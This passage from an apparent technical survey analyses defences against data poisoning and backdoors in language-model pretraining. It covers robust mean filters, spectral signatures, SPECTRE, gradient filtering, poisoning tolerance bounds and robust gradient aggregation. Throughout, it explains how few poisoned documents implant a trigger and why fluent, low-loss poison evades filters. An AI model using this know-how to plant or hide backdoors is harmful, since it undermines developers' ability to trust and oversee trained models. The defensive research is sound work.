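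ε · (δ/ε)² = δ²/ε

to the variance there. For normal data with variance 1 in every direction, the filter works as follows:

1. Compute the mean and the covariance matrix, which gives the variance of the data in any direction.
2. Find the direction v with the largest variance.
3. If that variance exceeds 1 by no more than a constant times ε · log(1/ε), stop and return the mean.
4. Otherwise, measure how far each point lies from the mean along v, and find a distance beyond which there are many more points than a normal distribution predicts.
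5. Remove the points beyond that distance and start again.

In an invented example, 1% of the points in a 2,500-dimensional dataset are outliers and the rest are standard normal. A typical clean point is 50 units from the centre. An adversary who puts every outlier 50 units out in the same direction moves the mean by 0.5 without putting any of them at an unusual distance. But the variance in that direction rises from 1 to about 26. Almost all clean points lie between −4 and 4 along that direction and the outliers lie at 50, so one cutoff removes all the outliers.

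If the adversary places the outliers only 5 units out, the mean moves by 0.05 and the variance is about 1.24. A cut at 4 still removes the outliers and hardly any clean points. At 2 units, the outliers are mixed in with the 5% of clean points at least that far out, and no cut would remove mainly outliers. The filter leaves them in, but they move the mean by only 0.02.

The filter thus targets only the outliers that can noticeably change the estimate of the mean, which *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* calls "consequential outliers".

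### Error rates at 1.6 documents per million

In Souly and colleagues' largest corpus, the poisoned share was 1.6 × 10⁻⁶. If clean documents were as long as the poisoned ones, that would be 250 documents in about 156 million. The table applies the known error rates to this share, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. Errors are in standard deviations, and the sample sizes assume 5,000 dimensions.

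| Assumption about clean data | Method | Error | Error at this share | Documents needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, known covariance | Tukey median | ε | 0.0000016 | d/ε², or 2 × 10¹⁵ |
| Normal, known covariance | Efficient algorithms | ε√(log(1/ε)) | 0.0000058 | d/ε², or 2 × 10¹⁵ |
| Variance at most σ² in every direction | Efficient algorithms | σ√ε | 0.0013 | d/ε, or 3 × 10⁹ |

The last rate is worse because the assumption is weaker. If we know only the variance of the clean data, a share ε of the clean points could lie σ/√ε from the centre. Those points would contribute σ√ε to the mean, and no method could tell them from poisoned points.

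These guarantees are of little use here, although the errors are tiny. A corpus of n = 156 million documents is about 20 times too small for even the last row. The ordinary sampling error of its mean, √(d/n), is about 0.006 standard deviations. If the poisoned documents are at a typical distance from the centre, about 71 standard deviations, they move the plain mean by only about 0.0001 standard deviations, so a robust estimate would be no better than the ordinary one.

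A backdoor doesn't require a noticeable error in the overall mean, which is the error the filter is designed to limit. It depends on what the model learns from the few documents that contain the trigger, and close to 100% of those can be poisoned.

### How far out must the poison lie?

A defender could still use the filter's second step, the search for the direction of largest variance, to look for poison. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, work out how poison changes the covariance matrix. If the clean data have covariance Σ_D, the poisoned data have covariance Σ_W, and their means differ by a vector Δ, the covariance of the mixture is

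(1 − ε)Σ_D + εΣ_W + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ.

In the direction of Δ, the last term adds a variance of ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖², where ‖Δ‖ is the length of the shift. Suppose a defender knows only that the clean variance is at most σ² in every direction. As a rough criterion, derived here for illustration, the poison becomes visible when it adds as much variance as the clean data may already have. That happens at

‖Δ‖ = σ / √(ε(1 − ε)),

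or about σ/√ε when ε is small. For 250 poisoned documents, the required shift depends on how many documents the defender examines together:

| Documents examined together | Poisoned share | Required shift (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| 156 million | 0.00016% | 790 |
| 1 million | 0.025% | 63 |
| 100,000 | 0.25% | 20 |
| 10,000 | 2.5% | 6.4 |
| 2,500 | 10% | 3.3 |

Tran and colleagues prove a stricter condition for removing the poison. If ‖Δ‖² is at least 6σ²/ε, some threshold along the direction of largest variance puts less than a share ε of each group on the wrong side. This condition requires a shift about 2.4 times as large, which is 1,900 standard deviations for the whole corpus and 7.7 when poison makes up 10% of the data.

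A document 790 standard deviations from the mean would be eleven times as far out as a typical one, so a simple check of distances would find it. Searching for directions helps only if it can find shifts smaller than the typical distance, √d standard deviations. By the formula above, the poisoned share then has to exceed about 1/d. With 250 poisoned documents and 5,000 dimensions, the group can contain at most about 1.25 million documents.

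A defender who knew the clean covariance exactly could do better. In normal data with equal variance in all directions, random sampling would raise the largest variance in this corpus by only about 1%, so a shift of about 80 standard deviations would be detectable. But nobody knows the covariance of clean web text that precisely, and 80 standard deviations is still more than the typical distance.

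Adding clean text makes detection harder. For a fixed number of poisoned documents, the shift needed to detect them grows with the square root of the group size.

### Finding the right groups

A defender therefore has to divide the corpus into groups before looking for outliers, so that the poison makes up a substantial share of at least one group. Grouping by source works if the attacker controls a single website, but not if they spread 250 documents over 250 sites.

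Grouping documents by shared strings is harder to evade, because every poisoned document has to contain the trigger. If the trigger is a fixed string, the group of documents containing it includes all the poison. But the filter finds outliers by comparing them with a clean majority, and if no clean document contains the string, the whole group is poison. The defender then has to look for unusual groups, and a web corpus has a vast number of rare strings. A test that raises a false alarm once in a thousand would flag about 10,000 clean groups out of ten million. This method would also miss a trigger such as a range of dates or a common company name, because the poisoned documents would share no rare string.

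The third option is to cluster documents by their representations. This works only if the model that produces the representations encodes the trigger clearly, and a model that has never learned the backdoor may not.

### Tests on image classifiers

In image classification, the labels sort the data into groups. An attacker who wants a network to mistake marked cars for cats adds pictures of marked cars labelled "cat", so all the poison ends up in one class. Tran and colleagues used CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small photographs with 5,000 training images each. They added 250 or 500 poisoned images to one class, 5% or 10% of its original size. Those shares would be very large in pretraining data, although the smaller count matches Souly and colleagues' 250 documents.

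They trained a network on the poisoned data and took every image's representation from one of its later layers. Within each class, they found the direction of largest variance and scored each image by its squared distance from the mean along that direction. They removed the images with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the assumed number of poisoned ones, and trained a new network on the rest. With 500 poisoned images, at most seven remained in any of the eight attacks in their main results. With 250, none remained in four of the attacks, and 57 remained in the worst case. The retrained networks misclassified marked images at most about one percentage point more often than a network trained on clean data.

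The same procedure failed on raw pixels, where ordinary variation between images hides the mark. Training amplifies the mark in the model's representation because the mark alone predicts the label. In pretraining, the developer therefore has to train a model that learns the backdoor before they can find the data that caused it.

How well the method works also depends on the type of attack. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested it on poisoned images that looked like normal members of their class and had similar representations. There were 100 poisoned images in a class of roughly 800. Although the defence was run on the poisoned class and could flag 135 images, it found none of the poisoned images for most of the class pairs tested, and about half of them in the best case.

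Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) explain another kind of failure in *SPECTRE*. Real representations vary much more in some directions than in others. A poisoned group can therefore be far from the clean data, relative to the clean spread in that direction, while the largest variance is still in another direction where clean images naturally vary a lot. Their remedy is whitening, which rescales the data so that clean points have the same variance in every direction. The shift needed to detect the poison then depends on the clean spread in the poison's own direction instead of the largest spread in any direction. Whitening makes poison most visible in the directions where clean data vary least, which are also the directions where attackers do best.

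Whitening requires a robust estimate of the clean covariance. Whitening with the ordinary covariance gives the whole dataset, including the poison, a variance of exactly 1 in every direction, so no direction stands out. In one test with 125 poisoned images, the method removed none without whitening, 51 with ordinary whitening and 124 with robust whitening.

The table compares attack success rates on CIFAR-10 after each defence. One trigger was a single coloured pixel, and the other was a faint striped pattern.

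| Trigger | Poisoned images | No defence | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel | 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Pixel | 250 | 89.0% | 88.0% | 0.1% |
| Pixel | 125 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 0.0% |
| Stripes | 500 | 97.5% | 97.6% | 0.4% |
| Stripes | 250 | 96.1% | 96.8% | 0.1% |
| Stripes | 125 | 91.2% | 91.6% | 0.0% |

With 125 poisoned pixel images, the older defence made the attack more successful because it removed clean images, which raised the poisoned share. It also failed with 250, although Tran and colleagues reported mostly good results for that number. The two teams used different pairs of classes and different marks, so the older method may be sensitive to such details.

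SPECTRE's weakness is the amount of data it requires. Robustly estimating a covariance matrix in d dimensions takes about d²/ε² examples, and Hayase and colleagues cite evidence that no efficient algorithm can manage with far fewer than d². Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Statistics*, list robust estimation among the problems where efficient algorithms seem unable to reach the theoretical optimum. The SPECTRE experiments used 4,096-dimensional representations but only 5,000 images per class, so the team first reduced the data to at most about 100 dimensions. They chose the exact number automatically because no fixed number worked in every experiment. With 20 dimensions, the method missed all the poison in at least one experiment, and with 100 it caught only 4% in the worst case.

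This conflicts with the need for small groups. In a group of 2,500 documents, 250 poisoned ones are easy to see in principle, but 2,500 points are too few to estimate the covariance of 5,000-dimensional representations.

Later results were less consistent. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tested SPECTRE on an attack against distillation, which compresses a training set into a few synthetic images. SPECTRE separated poisoned from clean examples in some cases on a data set of house numbers, but not on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy on a third data set never exceeded 50%.

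### Filtering by gradients

*Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) applies the filter to gradients instead of representations. It fits a model to all the data, computes each example's gradient at the fitted parameters, and scores the examples by their squared distance from the average gradient along the direction of largest variance. It draws a random threshold between zero and the highest score and removes every example above it, so an example's chance of removal is proportional to its score. It refits the model and repeats until the variance is small enough. If the clean gradients have variance at most σ² in every direction, the final parameters have a true average gradient of order σ√ε or less, regardless of the number of parameters.

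On a collection of spam and ordinary email with 1% outliers, Sever had a test error of 7.4%. Other defences had between 13.4% and 20.5%, and a model trained on clean data had 3%. On a drug-design data set with 10% outliers, Sever's mean squared error was 1.42, compared with 1.51 to 2.33 for the alternatives and 1.23 without outliers.

These outliers damaged the model's general accuracy. Tran and colleagues also tried robust optimisation methods of this kind on backdoors and could not reliably detect the poisoned images. A likely reason is that the fitted model has already learned the backdoor, so the poisoned examples no longer have large gradients. In the regression with a trigger, 250 poisoned documents bring the prediction to 0.83b, which leaves each document with 17% of its initial gradient.

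Scale is another obstacle. With 156 million documents and 13 billion parameters, the table of gradients would have about 2 × 10¹⁸ entries. A developer would have to compress the gradients drastically, which could lose the faint signal the method depends on.

### Tests on language data

Recent tests on text mostly use simpler filters than SPECTRE, such as quality classifiers, perplexity and training loss, some of which developers already run on web data. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) tested such filters on three published poison sets and their clean counterparts. The share of text that survived differed by at most 6.4 percentage points between poisoned and clean text, and sometimes more of the poisoned text survived. The paper also used a classifier that selects pretraining data to score text from Poison Fountain, a project that feeds deliberately flawed text to AI crawlers. Of that text, 42.6%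 scored above the threshold for keeping it, compared with 11.2% of real English web pages.

Some poison is much easier to catch. *Winter Soldier* (2025) implanted a behaviour through pretraining data without trying to disguise the poison, and a quality classifier rated every poisoned text as low quality. Souly and colleagues' documents ended in random tokens, so a perplexity filter would probably remove them. However, the pipelines in the 2026 test had no perplexity filter, even though that was the only filter that reacted to a rare-word trigger in poisoned reviews.

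Perplexity is a poor way to detect fluent poison. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), the poisoned examples had lower perplexity than the clean ones. On one task, a filter that removed high-perplexity examples, and was allowed to discard 5% of the clean ones, caught 2.8% of the poison, less than discarding examples at random at the same rate would have caught.

The researchers also ranked examples by their training loss, expecting poisoned examples to have a high loss. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a random poisoned example has a higher loss than a random clean one, so a useless filter would score 0.5. The AUROC was 0.029 on one task and 0.000 on the other two, which means poisoned examples almost always had a lower loss than clean ones. Removing the examples with the lowest loss would have worked, if the defender had known to do so. It would not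 have helped in *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025), where discarding the half of the data with the highest loss removed 48% of the poison, about as much as discarding a random half would.

Anomaly detectors did little better. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three of them and a language model that judged each example, and most configurations found no poison. The best had an F1 score of 0.378, where 1 means finding all the poison with no false alarms. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) gave some defenders exact knowledge of the attack and, for a test of word frequencies, a clean version of the same data set. It concludes overall that poisoning can survive defences that work on the data.

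An imprecise filter can still be useful in pretraining. Wrongly discarding 5% of 156 million documents would remove 7.8 million, but developers already throw away most of the web text they collect. How much poison the filter misses matters much more. In the 72-model study, 250 poisoned documents were enough and 100 were not, so removing 60% of the poison might have stopped the attack. An attacker who expected this could plant 625 documents instead. If the filter caught 98%, they would need to plant 12,500.

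### Can anyone tell a backdoor from a natural feature?

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that, without assumptions about the clean data or the attack, a trigger is indistinguishable from any other feature. If they are right, the failures so far may reflect a more fundamental problem than the shortcomings of particular methods.

In one experiment, they pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The labels stayed correct, and a data set could plausibly include some cats in hats. Networks trained on it were more likely to classify other objects as cats when a hat was added. Backdoors can also arise without an attacker. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make a network trained on the original ImageNet data classify it as a tennis ball, and an earlier study found that deer antlers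 have a similar effect on CIFAR-10.

Ordinary web text contains a pattern that is statistically very similar to the nonsense backdoor of Souly and colleagues. Many web pages include the placeholder text that designers use to fill empty layouts, which begins with "lorem ipsum" and continues in meaningless pseudo-Latin. A model that produces gibberish after those two words has learned this pattern correctly from ordinary pages.

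Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence depends on some assumption that an attacker can try to violate. Spectral signatures and SPECTRE assume that poisoned and clean examples have separate representations, and attacks designed to make those representations overlap have defeated such defences. Other methods assume that the trigger is small, or that the poison makes the model worse on clean data.

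They propose a different assumption, that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data. Let g(k) be the model's average output on examples with a certain feature, such as its margin in favour of the given label, when exactly k training examples have that feature. The strength of the feature is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

the effect of one more example. To estimate this for a red square in 1% of the CIFAR-10 images, they trained 100,000 networks on random halves of the data. They also developed a cheaper approximation, which detected a variety of standard attacks. If some natural feature were stronger than the trigger, they argue, that feature would itself make a better backdoor, so there would be no reason to flag the trigger first. In pretraining, however, a defender would have to compare an enormous number of features, and even a few hundred full training runs would be far too expensive.

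One reply is that robust statistics has always required assumptions. Suppose the clean distribution puts probability ε on its mean and zero probability on every other individual point. With clean data, the first value to appear twice is the mean. An adversary who may replace a share ε of the sample can delete every copy of that point and erase all information about the mean. Robust estimators are still useful because many real distributions are better behaved. Khaddaj and colleagues add that nobody has a comparable description of natural images, and the same is true of web text.

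A defender may also have more information than the argument allows. In *Pick your Poison*, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) assume the defender has a small set of images known to be clean. They found that using more poison makes a backdoor harder to remove but easier to detect. With trusted data amounting to 1% of the training set for CIFAR-10 and 2.5% for ImageNet, their methods repaired every poisoned model they tested and lowered accuracy by at most two percentage points. The repair changes the trained model without identifying the poisoned examples, so it does not require deciding which features are natural. It is unclear whether a similarly small trusted set would be enough for a language model, because text models have many more possible behaviours than an image classifier has labels.

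The argument also applies only to a feature's statistical form, not its content. Gibberish after "lorem ipsum" is harmless, while a command that uploads a user's credentials is unacceptable whether an attacker planted it or the model picked it up from a badly written tutorial. A developer who can list unacceptable behaviours could search the corpus for documents that teach them, without deciding which patterns are natural. This search would miss behaviours nobody thought to list, and would help little against poison like Clarke and colleagues' lists of numbers, whose content reveals nothing to a reader.

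## How much poison could any learner tolerate, and what would tolerance cost?

A developer who cannot find the poisoned documents could still try to train a model that behaves correctly despite being trained on them. Learning theorists have asked how much poison the best possible learner could withstand, usually ignoring how much computation it would need.

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) conjectures that if the most data-efficient learner needs n clean examples to get a particular input right, no defence can tolerate more than about N/n poisoned examples in a training set of N. With that much poison, a random sample of n examples contains about one poisoned example on average, so even a learner trained on only as many examples as it needs would probably be exposed to some.

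The conjecture assumes an adversary who knows the distribution of the clean data and can both add and remove examples. A learner gets an input right if it predicts the correct answer with at least some fixed probability, such as 90%, and the adversary wins by reducing it to random guessing. The number n varies between inputs. A handwritten 1 is easier to recognise than an 8, so it should take more poison to make a learner misread a 1.

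### Two distributions that look alike

The general argument for the conjecture starts with two distributions, P and Q, under which the same input has different correct labels. The total variation distance δ between them is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event. By the coupling lemma, one can draw pairs of examples, one from P and one from Q, so that the two differ with probability δ.

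This limits what anyone can learn from clean data. Among n pairs, the chance that at least one pair differs is at most nδ. If n is much smaller than 1/δ, the two samples are nearly always identical, and no learner can tell which distribution its data came from.

The adversary can also use the pairs to attack. It takes N examples from P and replaces each with its partner from Q, which changes δN of them on average. The result has exactly the same distribution as a clean sample from Q, so a learner that would be right under Q now gets the input wrong. If δ is 0.001, a learner needs at least on the order of 1,000 clean examples, and the adversary has to change about 1,000 examples in a million.

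Wang and colleagues worked this out for three tasks. In one, "bijection uncovering", the data fall into k groups, and the learner knows which examples belong together but not which label belongs to which group. The learner needs about k clean examples, and an adversary can defeat it by swapping two labels throughout the data, which changes 2N/k examples. The proof has to exclude learners that ignore their data and always give the same answer, so it requires that swapping two labels in the training data also swaps them in the learner's predictions, much as Davies and Gather's limits on breakdown points require equivariance.

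In "instance memorisation", the questions are unrelated and equally common, and the learner can only memorise the answers. With a million questions, it needs about 2.3 million examples to have a 90% chance of having seen any given one. In a training set of 20 million examples, each question appears about 20 times, so an adversary who deletes all 20 copies of a question forces the learner to guess its answer. The conjectured limit N/n, here 20 million divided by 2.3 million, is about 9, which is the right order of magnitude.

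The proof has a gap for the third task, which has k classes of normally distributed data. The paper shows that changing a share of order Δ/k of the data is enough, where Δ measures how much the input's distances from the two nearest classes differ. It also shows that n is at least of order k/Δ. The conjecture requires n to be at most of that order, but n can be larger because locating the centre of a class to within a small distance g takes about 1/g² examples, while Δ is only proportional to g.

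A simpler example, not from the paper, suggests that the conjecture is false as stated when labels are noisy. In this example, a single input has the label 1 in 51% of cases and 0 in the rest. A learner needs about 4,100 examples to identify the more common label with 90% confidence, so for a million examples the conjectured limit is around 240. But those million examples contain about 510,000 ones and 490,000 zeros, so an adversary would have to relabel about 10,000 of them to fool a learner that picks the majority label. The ratio between the two numbers grows as the labels approach an even split.

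The conjecture therefore seems most likely to hold where n is large because relevant examples are rare, as they are for obscure facts, and too pessimistic where n is large because of noise. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) still treats it as a conjecture and adds that it may overestimate the effect of attacks on general accuracy, because one set of poisoned examples would have to mislead the learner about many inputs at once.

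Experiments give some support to the link between data efficiency and tolerance. One defence trains many models on separate parts of the data and takes a majority vote. Wang and colleagues also trained the models on altered copies of their training images. On a dataset of traffic sign images, the models then reached the same accuracy with a quarter to a third of the data, and the number of poisoned examples that the vote could provably withstand more than tripled.

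### What learning theory allows

Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, studied when learning is possible against an adversary who knows which input the learner will face and changes m of the N training examples to make the learner get that input wrong. They assume that some rule in the learner's class labels all the clean data correctly. If m grows more slowly than N, for example like √N, any class that is learnable from clean data is also learnable under this attack.

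In one of their proofs, the defence is simply to train on a random sample of √(N/m) examples and discard the rest. If the adversary cannot predict the sample, the chance that it contains any poison is at most √(m/N). For a corpus of 156 million documents with 250 poisoned ones, the sample would have about 790 documents and a 0.13% chance of containing poison. The resulting model would almost certainly have no backdoor, but it would have learned almost nothing from so few documents.

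The result reverses if the adversary controls a fixed share of the data, however small. In Gao and colleagues' example, the inputs lie on two circles, one above the other, and the label depends only on the circle. The adversary relabels a short arc around the target and the opposite arc on the other circle. A tilted plane now separates the labels perfectly, and a learner accurate enough to detect an arc of that size will fit that plane. The adversary can do this for nearly any target, so the error under attack approaches 100% for every learner that would become arbitrarily accurate on clean data. The attack works because any learner able to fit genuine exceptions of that size can also fit false ones.

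A learner that accepts some error on clean data can do much better. Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, proved that when a perfect rule exists, the best achievable error under attack is of order

V · ε,

where V is the VC dimension, the measure of a class's flexibility, and ε is the contamination fraction. To keep the error below e, a learner can therefore tolerate on the order of eN/V poisoned examples. Learning theory's usual estimate of the clean examples needed for error e is about V/e, so this limit is again N/n, this time for the average input instead of a particular one.

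A deterministic learner is easy to poison when labels are noisy and split almost evenly. Suppose an input has the label 1 exactly half the time, so even the best prediction is wrong 50% of the time. Among a million such examples, the number of ones is usually within 1,000 of 500,000. An adversary who knows the next example's label can then make a majority vote wrong nearly every time by relabelling at most about 1,000 examples, or 0.1%. Hanneke and colleagues proved that an attack can force any deterministic learner to make about twice the unavoidable error.

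Randomizing the learner's predictions solves this problem. If its probability of predicting 1 rises gradually with the share of ones in its data, a small change to the data changes that probability only slightly. In *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) showed that the best excess error a randomized learner can achieve is of order √(Vε), apart from logarithmic factors, and that collecting more data does not reduce this limit if the contamination fraction stays fixed.

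Their proof shows why flexibility makes a learner vulnerable. With 1,000 equally common inputs whose labels are unrelated, the VC dimension is 1,000. An adversary who controls 0.01% of the data can put all of it on one target input, where it makes up 10% of the examples. The VC dimension V times the poisoned fraction ε is therefore the share of the target's examples that are poisoned.

### The best defence and ordinary training

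In all these results, the number of poisoned examples a learner can tolerate for a given required accuracy grows in proportion to the corpus. Yet in the experiments of Souly and colleagues, the number needed to implant a backdoor hardly changed as the corpus grew. These findings are compatible because the theorems describe the best possible defence, while the experiments used ordinary training with no defence.

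A rough calculation shows how far apart the two could be. Suppose the most data-efficient learner needs n clean documents to continue ordinary text sensibly after an unfamiliar string. Nobody knows n, so the table uses two guesses for illustration. Its smaller corpus is the largest one in the experiments, and its larger corpus has about 15 trillion tokens.

| Clean documents needed (n) | N/n for 156 million documents | N/n for 9 billion documents |
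|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1,560 | 90,000 |
| 10 million | 16 | 900 |

Undefended models withstood 100 poisoned documents in the smaller corpus, more than the 16 in the table. This is possible because the conjecture omits constant factors and covers much stronger attacks than random tokens after a trigger.

A more data-efficient learner needs fewer clean examples, which raises the limit N/n for a well-designed defence. Without a defence, the learner is more vulnerable because it also learns more from each poisoned document.

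Clean text without the trigger does not outweigh the poison, so a defence has to increase tolerance another way. The obvious one is to make the model ignore changes that only a few documents support.

### Twenty true documents and twenty false ones

If no set of m documents can change a model's answer to a question, the model cannot learn that answer from m documents. When a fact appears in only m documents, training without them must produce the same answer, so the model trained on them answers as if it had never read them. This holds for any architecture and any amount of computing power.

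Hanneke and colleagues express the same trade-off in terms of the learner's error without an attack and the share of inputs on which an adversary could change its prediction. The error under attack is at least the larger of these and at most their sum.

In an invented example, 20 web pages correctly state that an obscure engineer was born in Leeds. An attacker publishes 20 equally plausible pages stating that another engineer, whose birthplace appears nowhere else, was born in York. A model that learns any claim found in at least 20 documents will learn both birthplaces, and raising that threshold enough to exclude the attacker's claim would also exclude the correct one.

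The attacker could also contradict a fact. The next table compares two rules for such cases. Under the majority rule, the model gives whichever answer appears in more documents. Under the cautious rule, it gives an answer only if that answer leads by more than 250 documents, so 250 planted pages cannot make it assert something false.

| True documents | False documents | Majority rule | Cautious rule |
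|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | True answer | No answer |
| 0 | 20 | False answer | No answer |
| 20 | 250 | False answer | No answer |
| 300 | 250 | True answer | No answer |
| 600 | 250 | True answer | True answer |

The cautious rule loses every fact that appears in 250 documents or fewer, even if nobody attacks. An attacker with 250 documents can also stop it from answering on any fact that appears in up to 500, but the rule still gives the true answer for facts that appear in more than 500.

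Removing outliers can strengthen an attack when poisoned points outnumber genuine ones within a group. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* shows this with a simple classifier and three groups of 20 points, one of which receives 30 extra points with false labels. The classifier learns the false label for that group. A defence that discards the examples the classifier fits worst then removes genuine points and keeps the false ones.

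### What the long tail is worth

How much a developer would lose by ignoring rare documents depends on how much of what people ask about is rare. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, provides a way to calculate this. In the basic model, the data consist of many types of input, a few common and most of them rare, and the learner often cannot predict a type's label without having seen an example. If a type occurred j times among N training examples, its expected frequency is

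τ_j = E[α^(j+1) · (1 − α)^(N−j)] / E[α^j · (1 − α)^(N−j)],

where α is the frequency of a randomly chosen type and E denotes an average over types. A learner that gets the label of such a type wrong has an expected error at least τ_j higher than the best possible learner's.

Feldman applies this to a Zipf distribution, in which the i-th most common type has a frequency proportional to 1/i. With 50,000 types and 50,000 examples, about 17% of the examples are each the only one of their type. With ten possible labels, even the best learner would have an error rate of about 15%, and a learner that does not fit these examples would have one about 7 percentage points higher.

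The learner can't avoid this loss by memorising only the useful examples. An example that appears once may represent a type that will come up again, or it may be an outlier that never will, and nothing in the data distinguishes the two. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation research, makes the same point about mislabelled examples, which are statistically indistinguishable from useful examples of rare groups during training. A poisoned document about a rare subject is just as hard to tell from a useful one. But on a common subject, the other examples reveal the correct label, so memorising a false one would only do harm.

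The same distribution gives a rough idea of what a learner would lose by tolerating more than one poisoned document. The figures below, calculated for illustration, are the share of all inputs that belong to types expected to appear in the training data no more than a given number of times. In each column, the number of types equals the number of examples.

| Expected appearances | 50,000 examples | 1 billion examples |
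|---|---|---|
| At most 1 | 21% | 14% |
| At most 20 | 48% | 28% |
| At most 250 | 70% | 40% |

A bigger corpus reduces the loss from tolerating poison only slowly if it also brings in new subjects. These shares overstate that loss, because a learner can often work out the answer for a rare type from similar types, and it would get some of the rarest types wrong anyway.

Limiting how much any single example can affect a model also reduces accuracy in real training. In experiments Feldman cites, accuracy for the same kind of network fell from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits and from 92.8% to 82.7% on photographs of house numbers. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) reports that later studies of both images and text supported Feldman's theory, but says it is unclear how far such theoretical results apply to typical data sets. The loss of accuracy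 could also be larger than the theory implies, because *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorised rare examples also help a model with new combinations of them.

For language models, the best evidence concerns factual questions. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) counted the pretraining documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. Models answered more accurately when there were more such documents, and the paper found evidence that the relationship is causal. Larger models did better on rare facts, but the paper estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions with little support in the data.

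This somewhat weakens the objection to a tolerant learner. If a model rarely retains a fact from 20 documents anyway, it loses little by requiring more than 20. But developers want models to learn more from rare documents, and a fixed threshold would prevent that.

### Using more than the number of documents

The trade-off is unavoidable only if the learner has to withstand changes to any m documents. A developer who knows which documents an attacker could have written can require the learner to withstand changes to only those documents.

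Provenance is one source of such knowledge. Suppose the 20 true pages about the engineer come from eight unrelated websites and the 20 false ones from two. A model that requires three independent sources for a claim learns only the true one. But the original argument applies to sources as well as documents, so this model can't learn anything that only two sources report. This excludes a lot of specialised knowledge, which may come from a single archive or one enthusiast's website. The rule also protects the model only as long as attackers find it harder to obtain independent-looking websites than to write more pages.

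A model can accept a fact from a single document if the fact appears in trusted data. If a developer vets a random 1% of the corpus, there is an 18% chance that the vetted sample includes at least one of the 20 true pages. Vetting 10% raises the chance to 88%, but in a corpus of 156 million documents that means checking almost 16 million. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* suggests using a diverse, carefully annotated set of examples to detect attacks instead, but says the developer would need to know which groups an attacker might target.

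Giving reputable sources more weight is a compromise between these approaches. If a page from a reputable source counts as ten ordinary pages, 26 such pages pass the cautious rule's threshold of 250, while an attacker on the open web still needs 251. Facts that appear on no reputable pages and at most 250 ordinary ones are still excluded, and these probably include much local history and much writing in smaller languages. Reputable sources also become more attractive targets, because an attacker who can get pages into them needs only 26.

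Developers could also set different thresholds for different behaviours. A model that never ran a command it had learned from only 250 documents would lose little, since most commands an agent legitimately needs appear in far more. Applying the same threshold to birthplaces would remove many true facts. Separate thresholds fit the Lethal Dose Conjecture, which gives each input its own limit, but it is unclear how to build them into pretraining, where every document changes the same parameters.

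A model does not have to store rare facts in its parameters. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* found that letting a model look up relevant documents when it answers a question makes it less dependent on how often the fact appeared in pretraining. A model trained to ignore rare claims could still find the engineer's birthplace this way. It could also find the attacker's pages, but the system could show the user where the answer came from.

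## Would robust averaging of gradients protect pretraining?

A developer might not need to find the poisoned documents if each training step gave little weight to changes that only a few examples support. Robust aggregation is meant to do this by replacing the average of the gradients in a batch with a summary that a minority of those gradients cannot control.

### Averaging when machines fail

The idea comes from training on many machines. Each machine, called a worker, computes a gradient on its share of the data and sends it to a server, which averages the gradients and updates the model. Some workers may crash, miscalculate or belong to an attacker. Computer scientists call such arbitrary faults Byzantine. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, showed that one Byzantine worker is enough to dictate the result of any fixed weighted average.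 If the server computes λ₁g₁ + … + λₙgₙ, an attacker who controls worker n and wants the result U sends

gₙ = (U − λ₁g₁ − … − λₙ₋₁gₙ₋₁) / λₙ.

The main alternatives to the average, for n gradients of which at most f are bad, are:

- **Trimmed mean.** For each parameter separately, sort the n values, drop the f largest and the f smallest, and average the other n − 2f. Keeping only the middle value gives the coordinate-wise median.
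- **Geometric median.** Take the point v that minimises ‖g₁ − v‖ + … + ‖gₙ − v‖.
- **Krum.** Give each gradient a score, the sum of its squared distances to the n − f − 2 gradients closest to it, and use the gradient with the lowest score.
- **Per-example clipping.** Shorten every gradient longer than C to length C, then average: (1/n) · Σ gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖).
- **Centred clipping.** Start from a guess v, usually the result of the previous step, and clip the distances from it: v + (1/n) · Σ (gᵢ − v) · min(1, τ/‖gᵢ − v‖).

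Krum scores each gradient by its distance to only the nearest others, because a score based on all of them would fail against two colluding workers. One could send a huge vector that moves the average far away, and the other could send that average, which always has the smallest total squared distance to the rest.

In an invented example, four honest workers send the numbers 1, 2, 2 and 3, whose mean is 2, and a fifth sends a bad value.

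| Rule | Bad value is 100 | Bad value is 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 21.6 | 2.4 |
| Trimmed mean, f = 1 | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| Median | 2 | 2 |
| Krum, f = 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Clipping at C = 5 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| Centred clipping, v = 2 and τ = 2 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

All the robust rules withstand the bad value of 100. When the bad value is 4, which is barely unusual, both kinds of clipping give the same result as the plain mean.

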